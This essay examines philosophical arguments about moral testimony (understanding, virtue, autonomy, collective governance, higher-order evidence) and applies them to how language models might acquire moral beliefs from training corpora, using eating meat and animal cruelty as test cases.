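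Crisp argues that relying on moral testimony may involve a loss of autonomy. As Lee, Robson and Sinclair explain his view in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, a person who accepts such testimony hands control of their moral sensibility to somebody else. Crisp thinks this is always bad to some extent, even when deferring is the best choice overall. Howell objects that people can freely choose to defer, and that everybody's actions depend on outside influences. Crisp answers that the choice may be free, but the person is less autonomous once someone else has control.

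This complaint is hard to apply to a system at the start of training, which has no moral sensibility to hand over. It is also unclear who would gain control, since a million strangers could not agree to change a model's views the way a sage who changed his mind could change a devoted follower's. The developer could change the model's views by choosing which texts to include, so a pessimist who cares about autonomy should worry more about who selects the corpus than about whether its writers are anonymous.

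### Moral judgment as a shared task

Fileva rejects the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy because they all consider the believer in isolation. Nobody minds if Ruth lets Owen work out a restaurant tip because she can't be bothered, but if for the same reason she lets him work out whether a war is just, she has done something wrong, because people expect her at least to try to think it through. Fileva explains the difference with what she calls collective moral governance. In modern Western societies, people expect every competent adult to help the community find the right course, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They leave physics to specialists, but they think consulting everyone's "moral compass" makes them more likely to discover moral truths.

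On this account, unlike the others, aggregation creates a problem of its own. A training corpus contains more people's moral opinions than any assembly could hear, but a system that only repeats the balance of those opinions adds no judgment to them. If people then count its answer as one more opinion, they count the same writers twice. They may also stop thinking for themselves, in which case later corpora will contain fewer independent judgments.

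Fileva notes that dissent is evidence that the rest of us may be doing something wrong, because people usually suffer for it. Anonymous dissenters suffer much less, so their dissent is weaker evidence of conviction, although the community might never have heard it without anonymity.

Fileva's account describes what people in certain societies expect of one another, and she accepts that communities built around religious authority or respect for elders may expect something different. It is therefore unclear whether a language model has a duty to take part. If it doesn't, the presumption against deference applies to the people who consult the model, and Fileva's account gives no reason to object to how the model learned.

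### Revising a judgment and forming one

Lee and colleagues explore a more moderate view, on which people should never form a moral judgment on the basis of testimony but may sometimes revise one. They illustrate the difference with two history professors who have read the same books. One concludes that Richard III killed the princes in the Tower, and the other that he did not. When the second hears the first's opinion, she can treat it as first-order evidence about the princes. She can also treat it as higher-order evidence that she may have misread the books, which may give her a reason to become less confident or suspend judgment.

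The usual arguments for pessimism do not rule out the higher-order use of moral testimony, as a reason to doubt one's own judgment. Suppose Ruth has concluded after careful thought that eating meat is wrong, then learns that several equally careful friends disagree. If she becomes undecided, she has not adopted a new moral judgment without understanding or feeling. If she keeps her judgment but holds it less confidently, she still grasps the reasons for it. But if she decided that eating meat is permissible merely because her friends think so, she would be forming a new judgment on their word.

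Lee and colleagues think autonomy is also the best basis for objecting to revision, because someone who lets other people change her confidence seems to give up some control. They reply that the friends' testimony is direct evidence about how reliable Ruth's judgment is, and only indirect evidence about meat. If she learned that an undetectable drug had impaired her reasoning when she last considered the question, she ought to become less confident, and that would be a good example of thinking for herself.

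This view suits a person who consults a crowd. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some people saw how strangers had voted on a dilemma and then changed their verdict or became less confident. A moderate pessimist could approve of those who became less confident and object to those who adopted the opposite verdict. But even becoming less confident requires some care, because the higher-order use assumes that the other people have seen much the same evidence and judge about equally well, and Ruth can't tell whether the writers of unsigned posts do.

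Lee and colleagues tentatively propose another limit, which applies only to moral testimony. They imagine two people who judge moral questions equally reliably and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally avoids meat, while Bertie eats nothing but steak and invests in factory farms. Lee and colleagues think Sally's opinion should carry more weight, and perhaps that Bertie's should carry none. One possible explanation is that moral inquiry aims to align people's actions with the moral facts, and listening to Bertie does not advance that aim.

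If they are right, anonymity weakens even the higher-order use of moral testimony, because readers cannot tell from an unsigned condemnation of meat whether its writer eats it. But they report that not everyone shares their intuition. One reason to doubt it is that Bertie gains nothing from believing that his own diet is wrong, so his opinion is less likely than most to be wishful thinking. If he really is as reliable as Sally, a hearer who wants to know whether eating meat is wrong has little reason to ignore him.

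A larger difficulty is that if testimony can revise moral judgments but not form them, a system that starts training with none has nothing to revise. Training also does not separate revising a judgment from forming one. Suppose "permissible" and "wrong" are the only possible answers to a question about meat. A text that lowers the probability of "permissible" from 0.70 to 0.65 must raise the probability of "wrong" from 0.30 to 0.35. A model can also learn to reply that the question is controversial, which is the closest it comes to suspending judgment, but it learns this only if enough writers say so.

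The strictest response open to a moderate pessimist is to conclude that the system should have no moral beliefs based on verdicts, and should use verdicts only to learn what people think. That would rule out the belief that cruelty is wrong as well as any moral belief about eating meat. Another response is to treat training as a kind of childhood, in which it is acceptable to form moral judgments on testimony. The pessimist would then have to say when the childhood ends, which is not obvious from the training method, since the last text adjusts the weights in the same way as the first.

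The most promising response is to have the system form judgments by reasoning and then check them against the verdicts. A trained system might think through the arguments about meat, reach a tentative conclusion, and become less confident because so many careful writers disagree, as Ruth does. Agreement with the crowd would give it little reassurance, because the crowd also taught it how to reason about such questions. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would show that people can draw a different conclusion from similar material. This response works only if the system can form a moral judgment from something other than verdicts.

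### Arguments among the verdicts

Besides verdicts, a corpus contains arguments about slaughter, farmers' accounts of their work and descriptions of what pigs do when they are frightened. Pessimists have no objection to learning from these. In a passage quoted in *Some counterarguments against pessimism’s view on moral testimony* (flight747, 2018), Hopkins tells hearers to listen to other people's arguments and think for themselves, but not to be swayed by authority. Coady, who defends default trust in testimony, reacts similarly to moral criticism. When someone tells him that he is about to do something immoral, he writes, "I do not react by asking for his credentials but for his reasons" (quoted in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*).

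Under Howell's definition, someone defers only if another person's belief sustains their own, so following an argument does not count as deferring. If Owen tells Ruth that eating meat is wrong and she then sees why, his word may have prompted her belief but no longer supports it. She could keep the belief even if he changed his mind. In a later paper, Hills similarly distinguishes transmission, which gives a hearer second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge.

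Anonymity does little harm to an argument, because a reader can assess the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. Repeating an argument does not strengthen it, and conflict is useful because opponents supply objections. The writer's identity still matters for factual premises that the system cannot check, such as how long a pig takes to die.

According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, testimony can also give moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. The system cannot cooperate with the people who wrote its corpus, because it cannot tell them which step it failed to follow. But it can learn from exchanges in which someone else asked the question, such as a forum thread where Hazel explains to a sceptical angler why pain in fish changed her mind.

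This way out has two limits. First, arguments need premises. An argument against factory farming may start from the claim that suffering is bad, and if the system believes that only because people say so, its conclusion still depends on foundational deference. Descriptions might help, since someone who reads about a trapped animal's struggles may come to see them as a reason to free it. Second, though, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that first-personal experience is important for moral understanding, and that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for this. On that view, a system that has only read about pain may lack something that Ruth has, even if it can give all the right explanations.

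The other limit is that a system may process an argument without basing its belief on it. A student can recite a proof and still believe the theorem only because it is in the textbook. Two findings give some reason to suspect the same of models. Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed claims that many documents repeated, and retelling a story from another point of view sometimes changes a model's verdict. Neither finding shows the basis of a model's belief that cruelty is wrong.

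For a more direct test, pessimists could ask developers to train two copies of a model on the same arguments and descriptions about meat, but add 90 bare verdicts of "permissible" and 10 of "wrong" to one corpus and reverse the numbers in the other. If the two copies reached opposite conclusions, the verdicts must have made the difference. If they agreed, the developers could check whether removing the arguments changed the answer. They could also show the trained system a flaw in its stated reason for a belief and see whether its confidence fell, or give it unfamiliar cases in which the reason no longer applied. For example, a system that opposes a practice because it hurts fish should reconsider if it learns that the fish feel nothing. Hills's list would provide many of the questions for these tests.

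Passing such tests would show that the system's belief responds to reasons, but not that the reasons are good, since a careful argument can rest on a false premise. Passing should still satisfy a pessimist who worries only about deference, because people who think for themselves also make mistakes. It would not satisfy Hills, who says that nobody can understand why a false claim is true.

### The case for deferring

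Optimists think pessimists underestimate the advantages of relying on other people. Sliwa describes Susan, whose friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan can't decide whether this is bullying, and she knows she is inclined to excuse her friends, so she asks somebody less involved. Other people may also be better at recognising certain wrongs because they have had more practice, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. For example, someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness.

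Both advantages depend on who the other person is. Susan avoids her own bias only if she asks someone who does not share it, and most people who write about meat also eat it. A corpus contains the opinions of people with unusual experience of unfairness or of animals, but when they do not mention that experience, the system cannot use it to decide whose opinion should count for more.

Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, argue for deference with a story about Gillian, a sailor shipwrecked on an island at war. She will have to make urgent moral decisions without time to reflect. She can take either an e-reader that tells her what a moral expert believes or a pill that speeds up her reasoning, so that she quickly reaches the conclusions she would have reached with plenty of time. The paper defines a moral expert as someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly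 more likely to be true than a non-expert's. A strict pessimist would have to recommend the pill, although Gillian would be more likely to do wrong with it than with the e-reader.

Reisner and Van Weelden find this advice self-indulgent, because other people would suffer for the sake of Gillian's understanding or virtue. Like Enoch, they hold that it is wrong to knowingly make yourself more likely to act wrongly. They accept that there may be some reason not to defer, but argue that it can be outweighed, and that pessimists have not shown that it ever outweighs the reasons to defer when a reliable expert is available. They call this the "pro tanto problem". Crisp and Fileva can accept much of this, since both allow that deferring is sometimes right.

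The argument is in one way stronger for a language model than for Gillian. The pill would help her because she already has moral views to reason from. A system at the start of training has none, and if it doesn't take them from other people, it will still have none. Such a system would be dangerous for the animals if it wrote the rules for a petting zoo. Even a strict pessimist should admit that preventing cruelty matters more than how the system came to oppose it.

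But a corpus is more like an e-reader on which everyone who ever visited the island, reliable or not, has left unsigned advice. The advice about torture for amusement is almost unanimous and there is some reason to trust it, so the argument from risk favours accepting it. The advice about eating meat conflicts, and Gillian cannot tell which entries came from experts. An optimist could tell the system to be cautious when it might contribute to serious suffering, but how cautious it should be depends on how much an animal's suffering should count, which is part of the dispute. Optimists therefore have no better grounds than pessimists for an unqualified verdict on eating meat.

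### Where each kind of pessimism leads

The various kinds of pessimism lead to different conclusions about cruelty, but none supports an unqualified verdict on meat based on testimony alone.

| Basis of the objection | What changes with a corpus | Torturing an animal for amusement is wrong | Eating meat is wrong, or permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable speakers are hard to find | Worse, because the system cannot assess most writers | Knowledge only if the agreement is independent enough | No knowledge of either |
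| Testimony does not give understanding | No different for verdicts, and arguments can help | Acceptable if the system can explain the belief and extend it to new cases | A view it has reasoned out, held with caution |
| Deference bypasses virtue | Worse where the writers conflict | Acceptable if the belief fits the system's other responses | No verdict while its answers change with the context |
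| Moral judgment requires feeling | No different | Depends on whether the system has feelings | The same |
| Deference reduces autonomy | The developer's choices matter more than the writers' names | Regrettable at most | The same objection to either verdict, more so if the developer chose the side |
| Everyone should contribute a judgment | Worse, because people may count the same opinions twice | May state it, since people have already judged the matter widely | Should give people the arguments and leave them to judge |
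| Testimony may revise judgments but not form them | Worse, because the system starts with nothing to revise | Needs an exception for beginners, or a basis in reasoning | May use the disagreement to lower its confidence in a view it has reasoned out |

The pessimist who objects to missing understanding has the most demanding and most useful advice for a developer. The developer could meet the objection by showing that the system can recognise an unfamiliar form of cruelty and explain what is wrong with it, but not by adding testimony from more people who condemn cruelty. This pessimist could accept one system concluding that eating meat is wrong and another concluding that it is permissible, provided that each had worked through the arguments and would change its mind if they failed. Hills would add that at most one of them could understand why its conclusion was true.

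A pessimist who makes no exception for beginners has to accept a much less attractive result, in which the system could report that almost everyone condemns torturing animals and describe their reasons, but could not treat the condemnation as correct when it acted. Ruth's parents told her not to hurt the cat long before she could have said why it was wrong, and few pessimists think they should have waited until she could.
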